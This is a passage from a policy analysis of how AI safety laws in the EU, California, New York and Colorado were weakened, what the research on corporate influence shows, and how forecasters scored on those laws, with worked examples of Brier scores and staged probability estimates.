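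Lawmakers weakened scope and outside checks at least as much as penalties. They narrowed the scope of all six texts, and removed or postponed testing in four of the five that allow a comparison. Some of the lost checks would have let an outsider overrule a company before its product went on sale. One version of SB 1047 required an auditor's certificate before each release, and the European Parliament wanted to give authorities three months to object when a company declared its system low-risk. Lawmakers were more willing to create offices that act after release, such as New York's. An exception is the EU's code of practice, which requires outside evaluation before release, but the evaluator has no veto.

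Publishing duties survived better. The EU extended its requirement for a summary of training data to all general-purpose models, and New York added a required report on each new model. White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* points out that the Omnibus left most of the AI Act's transparency requirements on their original schedule. For example, new systems that generate images, sound, video or text had to label their output from 2 August 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Only systems already on the market had longer, until 2 December. But some publishing duties lost much of their content. Californian developers now send the state summaries of risk assessments that an earlier draft would have made them publish.

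Incident reporting survived only in part. California and New York kept short deadlines but removed some events from the list that companies must report. Colorado dropped reporting entirely, but its duty had been unusual because it required a company to tell the attorney general that its own system had discriminated. Whistleblower protection survived only in California, in a narrower form.

Higher thresholds helped smaller firms, and the EU has begun to extend that help to larger ones. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) lists wider exemptions for "small mid-cap" companies among the main changes in the Omnibus. The claim that thresholds also protect domestic developers holds only for Europe, where Mistral and Aleph Alpha at first fell below the threshold for the strictest duties. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes President Macron's "overt lobbying" for exemptions for open-source providers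 such as Mistral. American thresholds, by contrast, put the fullest duties on the largest American developers, and New York deleted a clause reportedly aimed at the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

New bans passed where the harm was vivid and few companies had a stake in it. The Omnibus banned AI systems for making sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material while loosening other rules. Fudan University compared the negotiating positions and called the result a "selective adjustment", with agreement on later deadlines, disagreement over fundamental rights and some expansion to cover new risks. The bans place little burden on most AI companies because a general image generator with adequate safeguards remains legal.

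Yet Minnesota passed a similar ban on fake nudes even though xAI objected strongly enough to sue. The bans on releasing dangerous models failed, although a disease engineered with an AI model's help is at least as vivid a harm as a fake nude. A better explanation may be that deepfakes already had identifiable victims, while AI-assisted mass killing was still a prediction. This explanation is hard to separate from company influence, because the companies with most to lose from a release ban are also the largest.

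### How far competitiveness explains the changes

Only one of the 27 graded cells is "documented", though competitiveness arguments have documented links to smaller changes inside other cells. Lawmakers cited the burden on small firms when they weakened the EU's duty to train staff and when they first exempted smaller developers from SB 53. Colorado's leaders cited costs to local businesses when they promised to end mandatory reporting to the attorney general. In Britain, the business secretary feared losing access to foreign models. None of these documented changes is linked to the race with China, although that argument was prominent in American debates.

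A change easily qualifies as "plausible", because companies made competitiveness arguments against nearly every bill. Several of the largest changes also have a documented cause other than competitiveness. EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties because standards were late, New York rewrote the RAISE Act to match California's law, and California chose disclosure partly because evidence about AI risks was limited.

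The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents the Omnibus as part of a simplification agenda "to boost Europe's competitiveness". According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission has proposed ten simplification packages since February 2025, on subjects including farming, chemicals, cars and food safety. This general drive to cut business costs could have extended to the AI Act even without a campaign by AI companies, although the drive was itself a response to competitiveness arguments.

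### Research on corporate influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) tried to measure industry's influence more directly in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, using 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts, mostly American, in January and February 2024. They were looking for "regulatory capture", which they define as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and harms the public interest. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions lawmakers discuss, as an important channel of influence. In 13, they named direct advocacy. Companies regularly told policymakers that America had to avoid regulation to win an AI "arms race" with China.

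Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American policy on general-purpose AI. They worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules or none, such as exemptions for particular companies or duties shifted from developers to their customers. Several of these worries match what happened later. But the researchers chose the experts partly through referrals, interviewed nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, and showed interviewees a list of possible channels of influence before asking which mattered. The study is good evidence of how experts believed lobbying worked in early 2024, but it cannot show why a particular clause changed.

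The definition of capture also makes it hard to classify these changes. Competitiveness was one of the 14 goals for AI regulation that the experts named. If a stronger domestic industry is in the public interest, loosening a rule for that purpose may not be capture, even if companies asked for it.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) coded 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles. The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles the researchers collected themselves, but in only 3% of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. Before discussing their differences, the two people coding each article chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The researchers also count a government's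 adoption of industry's framing as a mechanism of capture, so a minister who sincerely agrees with a company may be coded as captured. They acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs.

Consultation responses are a more reliable guide to what companies want than news reports are. The national differences that Tallberg and colleagues found are consistent with France and Germany's later opposition to binding rules for models, but the study measured preferences in 2020, not whether anyone acted on them. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of consultations in three countries, found that individuals made up 36% of Australia's respondents and firms about 24%. It argues that policymakers were not really listening to citizens, so a large share of the responses doesn't guarantee influence.

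*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 US federal consultations about AI. The researchers used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared comments of equal length. Universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as individual businesses. This gives little support to the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence through public comments alone. It also fits poorly with companies' calls for evidence-based policy.

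Companies can still persuade officials in private meetings or through the press. Tran and colleagues could not test whether the comments changed any rule, because many of the consultations had not led to one. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. An official reply to a company is therefore poor evidence that the company got what it asked for.

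*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies can use their own safety work, such as model evaluations, to steer lawmakers towards voluntary standards that industry controls. This form of influence does not depend on competitiveness arguments. One of the paper's examples is Dario Amodei's comment on SB 1047 that the immaturity of evaluation science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

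This fits SB 53 well, since developers write their own safety frameworks and set their own danger thresholds. But Yew and Judge examine what such arguments can achieve and don't measure how often they succeed, and a company that sincerely believed the science was immature would make the same arguments. California's independent experts agreed that the science was immature but still wanted outside assessment, and SB 53 lost its audit requirement anyway.

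The most detailed study of a single change is Wang (2025), *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University. Wang reconstructed the EU negotiations step by step and compared rival explanations with the sequence of events. Wang argues that European start-ups, rather than large American companies, brought about the softer rules of December 2023 because they had better access to national governments, more credible information and values closer to the EU's. Corporate Europe Observatory also thinks that the start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales", though it reports that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests of all kinds.

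The timing supports this account, because the three governments came out against binding rules after the start-ups had lobbied them. But Wang underrates the American companies' influence when describing EU lawmakers as unmoved by them before June 2023. By then Parliament had dropped an amendment that OpenAI opposed. Microsoft and Google also wanted lighter rules that autumn, which may be partly why the start-ups succeeded.

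### Opening bids

A sponsor who expects to lose parts of a bill in negotiation has a reason to ask for more than they want. If drafters include some clauses only to trade them away, a weakened clause may be evidence of what was conceded to reach a deal, and little evidence of how persuasive anyone's argument was. EU procedure encourages overasking, since Parliament and the Council each adopt a position before they bargain. Supporters of looser rules can also ask for more than they expect to get. The Commission proposed to end both the registration of exempt systems and companies' binding duty to train staff, and negotiators kept weaker versions of both.

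Some deleted provisions do not appear to have been added as bargaining chips. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's committee added yearly audits to SB 53 in July 2025, but the bill no longer included them by September. In December 2026 she introduced a bill to put evaluators inside the labs, which suggests that she wanted the audits for their own sake. The concessions on SB 1047 did not end industry opposition. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* observes that large parts of the industry fought the bill "with all their might", although it covered only a very narrow class of models.

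Colorado is the hardest case to explain as a compromise between opening positions, because lawmakers deleted duties that even the business groups' draft would have kept in a looser form. A compromise does not normally go further than either side first asked. Even where opening positions do explain a change, competitiveness may also have played a part, because the other side still needed a reason to push for it.

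### Legal doubt and security

Legal doubt explains a few changes well. Colorado removed the features that the US Justice Department had called unconstitutional, and Governor Hochul's objection to undefined terms in the RAISE Act had some merit. But legal doubt does not always lead to changes. EU negotiators kept their filter for high-risk systems despite a warning from Parliament's lawyers.

The race with China is partly a security argument against regulating AI, but fear of cyberattacks has become a security argument for it. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the administration, which had dismissed safety concerns, turned in 2026 to having the Commerce Department review AI models. By then, the National Security Agency was using an advanced model to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft products.

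Security also helps explain which harms remained covered. The EU's code of practice kept cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction on its compulsory list but dropped large-scale discrimination. Colorado repealed its separate duty to prevent discrimination, while California and New York passed laws on catastrophic risk. One exception is New York's release ban, which lawmakers dropped even though it covered weapons of mass destruction.

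### Whether the changes made the laws better

A weaker provision is not necessarily worse. Lawmakers had good reasons apart from competitiveness to clarify SB 1047's shutdown duty and to take clerical software off the EU's high-risk list.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues more broadly for less legislation. He says that general laws on harm, fraud and contracts can already deal with most problems that new technology causes, and that laws written for one technology commit legislators to decisions before anyone understands the issues and then become hard to update. On this reasoning, Colorado improved its law, because ordinary discrimination law still applies to a biased hiring tool. But general law mostly acts after someone has been harmed and can prove it, and a single rejected applicant can rarely prove discrimination.

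Dickinson also expects large technology companies to shape AI laws to entrench incumbents. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes central regulation too, but argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. The changes to these six texts fit the second view better, because large developers mostly asked for lighter duties and the duties that remain fall most heavily on them. Only three of the interviews by Wei and colleagues touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition.

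There is also a theoretical reason to doubt the popular proposal to regulate uses of AI but not the underlying models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator that sets a minimum safety standard, a developer that builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist company that adapts it. A weak standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than no standard would, because a developer that knows its customers must fix safety problems has less reason to fix them itself. Suitable standards for both companies can improve safety and performance together.

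The model shows that such an effect is possible but not how large it would be in practice, and it assumes strict penalties for companies that fall short. It still counts against the plan by France, Germany and Italy to have binding rules only for uses of AI, and against the similar argument by opponents of SB 1047.

Deleting a clause is harder to defend as better drafting when lawmakers could have fixed it, as with New York's release ban, or had already fixed it, as with SB 53's audits.

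## What the record teaches forecasters of AI legislation

Forecasters published dates and probabilities for most of these laws. They were fairly good at predicting whether a bill would become law. Few tried to predict which provisions would survive, though that often mattered more.

### The 2022 forecast of the AI Act's influence

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung predicted how far the EU's AI rules would spread. They expected some companies to sell EU-compliant products outside the EU (a "de facto" effect) and some governments to copy the rules (a "de jure" effect). The table compares their main predictions with events up to early December 2026.

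| Prediction, August 2022 | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers may need another one to two years to finish the Act | Political deal after 16 months; in force after about 24 | Right |
| Lawmakers may add duties for foundation models | They did | Right |
| The US is unlikely to pass stricter legislation than the EU | No federal law on frontier AI | Right so far |
| Large US companies are likely to follow some high-risk rules outside the EU | Main duties postponed to December 2027 | Untested |
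| Other governments are likely to copy parts of the Act, China more so than the US | No British law; Colorado regulated similar uses, then repealed its main duties | Little sign in Britain or the US |
| California's rules might influence federal ones | No federal law, but New York copied much of SB 53 | Wrong so far, though the text did spread |

Some of these predictions were too cautious to deserve much credit. OpenAI was already lobbying against duties for general-purpose systems in June 2022, so it was safe to predict that lawmakers might add some.

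Siegmann and Anderljung were too optimistic about the EU's ability to produce workable rules, which they thought companies would be more likely to adopt elsewhere. Late standards and guidelines helped to postpone the Act's high-risk duties, which the two researchers had most expected large American companies to apply outside the EU.

They also thought the spread of EU rules could make regulation stricter around the world. Copying made regulation less strict in New York, where the governor replaced a bill that banned unsafe releases with one based on California's disclosure law. Axios (2025) described the two states as setting de facto safety rules for the country's frontier developers. A forecaster therefore has to ask whether lawmakers will copy an existing text and, if so, which one.

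### Forecasts for individual bills

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and a forecaster who was certain and wrong scores 1.

A forecast's score depends heavily on when the forecast was made. In Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), the final forecast that the bill would become law was 1%, but this is not impressive because the question stayed open until the day after the veto. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* avoids this problem by using the forecast from a quarter of the way through the period each question was open. For SB 1047, that would have been about 20 August, before the legislature's final votes.

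The next table scores five earlier forecasts. The first is the combined estimate of 33 people in Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023). The other four are prices on Manifold, where people bet mostly with play money. The two from September 2024 come from *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*, and the later two come from *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* and *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026*.

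| Event | Date of forecast | Forecast | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament adopts its position on the AI Act by 16 June 2023 | June 2023 | 62% | Yes | 0.144 |
| SB 1047 becomes law | September 2024 | 26% | No | 0.068 |
| California's AI Transparency Act becomes law in 2024 | September 2024 | 61% | Yes | 0.152 |
| California enacts an AI safety bill in 2025 | Shortly before Newsom signed SB 53 | 52% | Yes | 0.230 |
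| RAISE Act becomes law by 1 January 2026 | Autumn 2025 | 62% | Yes | 0.144 |

The average score is 0.148, clearly better than always answering 50%, and every forecast was on the right side of 50%. But five forecasts are too few to show skill, and some of these markets had very few traders.

The RAISE Act shows how much the choice of forecast date matters. The price on Manifold was 70% in early December 2025 but only 43% later that month, although Hochul signed the bill on the 19th. Using 43% instead of 62% would worsen the average in the table to 0.184. The combined forecast in Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025) was just as unstable, jumping 28 percentage points in one day to 59%.

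Knowledge of the case was more useful than the base rate for forecasting the veto of SB 1047. A participant in the online discussion *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* pointed out that governors veto only about 15% of bills. Others, who put the chance of a veto at 60% and 80%, replied that this bill was unusual because Nancy Pelosi had publicly opposed it and Newsom had national ambitions. When Newsom vetoed the bill, a forecast of 15% would have received a Brier score of 0.72, compared with 0.05 for the 77% on Manifold that September.

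Manifold traders also estimated a 12% chance that at least two AI organisations would move significant operations out of California and blame SB 1047 if it passed. The veto meant this forecast could not be tested, but the low estimate suggests that the traders did not take the threat of relocation very seriously.

### Misjudging a negotiation

Observers of the AI Act were first too optimistic and then too pessimistic. In October 2023 the Parliament's co-negotiator Dragoș Tudorache predicted that one more trilogue, perhaps in mid-November, could produce a deal, Euronews reported. Soon after, IAPP's *EU AI Act negotiations face tight timeline ahead of EU elections* reported that Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, gave only a 50-50 chance of finishing the text in time. After France, Germany and Italy circulated their non-paper, *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*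 (Meyer, 2023) described the Act as faltering. Negotiators reached a deal less than two weeks later.

A public deadlock late in a negotiation is therefore weak evidence that the whole law will fail. Governments sometimes threaten to block an agreement to get better terms, and the non-paper did not ask for the Act to be abandoned. It was better evidence of what would happen to the rules for general-purpose models, which the three governments had singled out.

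Dates became easier to forecast once a deal existed. Forecasters answering Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023) gave a final estimate of a 16% chance of official publication before 25 May 2024, and the Act was published that July. Schoenegger (2021) asked for the adoption date in *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* The final community estimate was nine days too late, though most of the uncertainty had gone by then.

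The federal moratorium on state AI laws was harder to predict. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* admits that its author wrote, the day before the Senate vote, that AI safety groups kept "losing every single major policy fight". Senator Marsha Blackburn then withdrew from a compromise, and within 24 hours the moratorium had failed.

The 99 to 1 vote makes this error look worse than it was. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described the vote as overwhelming opposition, but *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* quotes the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who said Republican leaders arranged a near-unanimous vote to reunite their members after the deal collapsed. Chilson called the result a really close win. If he is right, a 50% forecast a week earlier would have been reasonable, and a forecaster who treated the next attempt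 at preemption as hopeless would have been overconfident.

### Why forecast provisions instead of bills

The answer to a question about a bill can be clear but reveal little about what the law requires. The creator of the RAISE Act market had to decide whether the rewritten law was still the same bill. According to Manifold, the creator first ruled that a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53 would not count, then asked two AI models to compare the texts. The market settled on 9 January 2026 based on both models' conclusion that the act had become law.

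The rewritten act did not ban the release of dangerous models. Traders who bet that the act would become law were right, but anyone who used the market price to estimate the chance of a release ban would have been badly misled.

Other markets had similar problems. Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* would have counted a much weaker law unless lawmakers had cut the bill so far that it did essentially nothing. In Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?*, the creator ruled that a penalty of $500 million per state would not amount to a moratorium but $40 billion might. By contrast, Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) would have counted a moratorium of any length, even one tied only to federal funding.

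The word "enforcement" can be just as misleading. In spring 2026, traders in Manifold's *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action* saw a 63% chance that the EU would take enforcement action against a frontier developer that year. Under the market's rules, a formal request for information counts as enforcement action, so the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic appear to qualify, although the Commission has not fined anyone.

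A few forecasting questions concerned specific provisions. Manifold's *Will California AI bill (SB-1047) be signed into law* asked whether the law would include a "kill switch". Even this question was too loose to capture the change lawmakers made, because they narrowed the shutdown duty without removing it. Beck, Aldred and Morrison (2023), in *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?*, likewise asked about a type of rule but not how strict it would be. A better question would name the duty, who must comply and when it takes effect.

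### Multiplying the chances at each stage

A provision has to get through several stages before it affects anyone. For a US state bill, the calculation is:

P(in force on time) = P(passes with the provision) × P(signed) × P(survives a rewrite) × P(starts on time)

Each probability assumes that the provision got through the stages before it. For example, the probability that a governor signs should apply only to bills that reach the governor with the provision still in them.

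Most bills fail at the first stage. MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* counted 694 AI bills in 45 states in 2024, and 90 of them (13%) had become law. The 13% already accounts for vetoes, so a forecaster who multiplied it by the rate at which governors sign bills would count the risk of a veto twice. A bill can also lose a key clause before it passes. In 2025 Connecticut's Senate approved an AI bill only after removing many of the duties to reduce discrimination, according to MultiState's *Congress’ Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* (2025).

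The rewrite stage matters most in New York, where Hochul has used chapter amendments on about one bill in seven. The risk to a given clause is lower because some amendments only fix technical details, but a clause that large companies oppose is at much greater risk than average.

Laws can also start late. Of five sets of AI duties with a fixed starting date, the EU's rules for general-purpose models and SB 53 began on time. Lawmakers delayed the EU's high-risk rules, Colorado's 2024 act and, according to Latham & Watkins, California's AI Transparency Act, which was originally due to start in January 2026.

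With so few cases, the raw proportions are too extreme. Only one governor has signed a bill that contained a ban on unsafe release, and the ban did not survive the rewrite, but it would be silly to conclude that such a ban can never survive. A simple correction is Laplace's rule of succession:

estimated chance = (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

After one case with no success, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success in the next case at one third. A forecaster should treat that as a starting point and adjust it for what is known about the particular bill.

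### A worked example

Suppose a powerful state senator introduces a bill that would ban the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. As in New York, the governor can negotiate changes after the bill passes. The probabilities in this table are illustrative.

| Stage | Ordinary year | After a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature passes the bill with the ban | 30% | 50% |
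| Governor signs the bill | 60% | 80% |
| Ban survives the rewrite | 33% | 60% |
| Ban starts on time | 75% | 80% |
| Ban is in force on time | 4.5% | 19% |

The 30% figure is a judgement, set above the 13% base rate because most AI bills never have a powerful sponsor. The other ordinary-year figures come from Laplace's rule. Governors signed two of the three bills that would have imposed duties on frontier developers, so the rule gives 60%. The figure for a rewrite is based on the RAISE Act. Both sets of frontier duties that have reached their starting date began on time, so the rule gives 75%.

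In an ordinary year, the chance that the bill becomes law with the ban included is 30% × 60%, or 18%. This is four times the chance that the ban takes effect on time. The chance that the bill passes in any form is higher, because it could also pass without the ban.

A serious incident raises the final probability about fourfold because the ban becomes more likely to pass every stage, though not certain to pass any. The biggest uncertainty is whether the governor would still remove the ban. If its chance of surviving the rewrite stayed at 33% while its chances at the other stages improved, the final probability would be 11% instead of 19%.

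The timing of an incident also matters, because a governor may act on a bill months after lawmakers pass it. Hochul vetoed a ban on non-compete agreements in December 2023, six months after it passed, according to MultiState. An incident in May might persuade legislators but no longer worry the governor by December.

A forecast made before any incident should also allow for the chance of one. If the chance of a serious incident during the session is 25%, the forecast becomes:

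0.75 × 4.5% + 0.25 × 19% ≈ 8%

A forecaster who gives 4.5% in January has in effect assumed that nothing serious will happen.

### How much a competitiveness argument should change a forecast

A new warning about lost competitiveness should barely change a forecast, because companies give such warnings about nearly every AI bill. Suppose such warnings appear in 95% of cases where lawmakers weaken a provision and in 90% of cases where they don't. A forecaster who began with a 50% chance that lawmakers would weaken the provision should then move only to about 51%. The same reasoning applies to any argument that is almost always present.

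An objection is more informative when it comes from someone who can change the text. If governors object in 60% of the cases where a provision is later weakened and in only 10% of the others, a forecaster who put the chance of weakening at 50% should raise it to 86% after an objection. The governors of Colorado and Connecticut both objected to duties that lawmakers later weakened or dropped. Delays in technical standards were a similarly useful warning that the EU's high-risk rules might not start on time.

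Official assurances deserve less weight. The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules only four months after ruling out a pause.

### Few cases and changing moods

This method's biggest weakness is that the record contains only a handful of laws, and they influenced one another. New York's rewrite followed California's text, so the two laws are not independent evidence that legislators prefer disclosure. Forecasts covering several states have the same problem. If five states each had an independent 4.5% chance of enforcing a release ban on time, the chance that at least one would do so would be 21%. If the other four copied whatever the first did, the chance would remain 4.5%. The true chance is probably between these figures, since lawmakers borrow from other states but don't always copy them.

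Recent trends are also an unreliable guide. A forecaster in early 2026, having seen a veto, a postponement and several weakened laws, might have expected every strict proposal to fail. Transformer had argued after the moratorium's defeat that success for AI safety groups "still looks rather distant" when their interests differ from those of more powerful allies. By that November, California's governor was recommending powers to shut down models. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* had warned against overreacting in either direction, noting that the political mood on AI changes every few months.

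Traders on Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* also changed their estimate, from a 38% chance in November 2025 to 24% by spring 2026. Congress had passed no preemption law by early December.

Assuming that the stricter mood of late 2026 will last would be just as risky. California's new bills have yet to pass a committee, and a new governor will decide on them. British ministers reacted to the same incidents by seeking new powers in October, but by December the business secretary was opposing compulsory tests. One year of serious incidents justifies raising the estimated probability of a release ban, but it is too little evidence to determine by how much.
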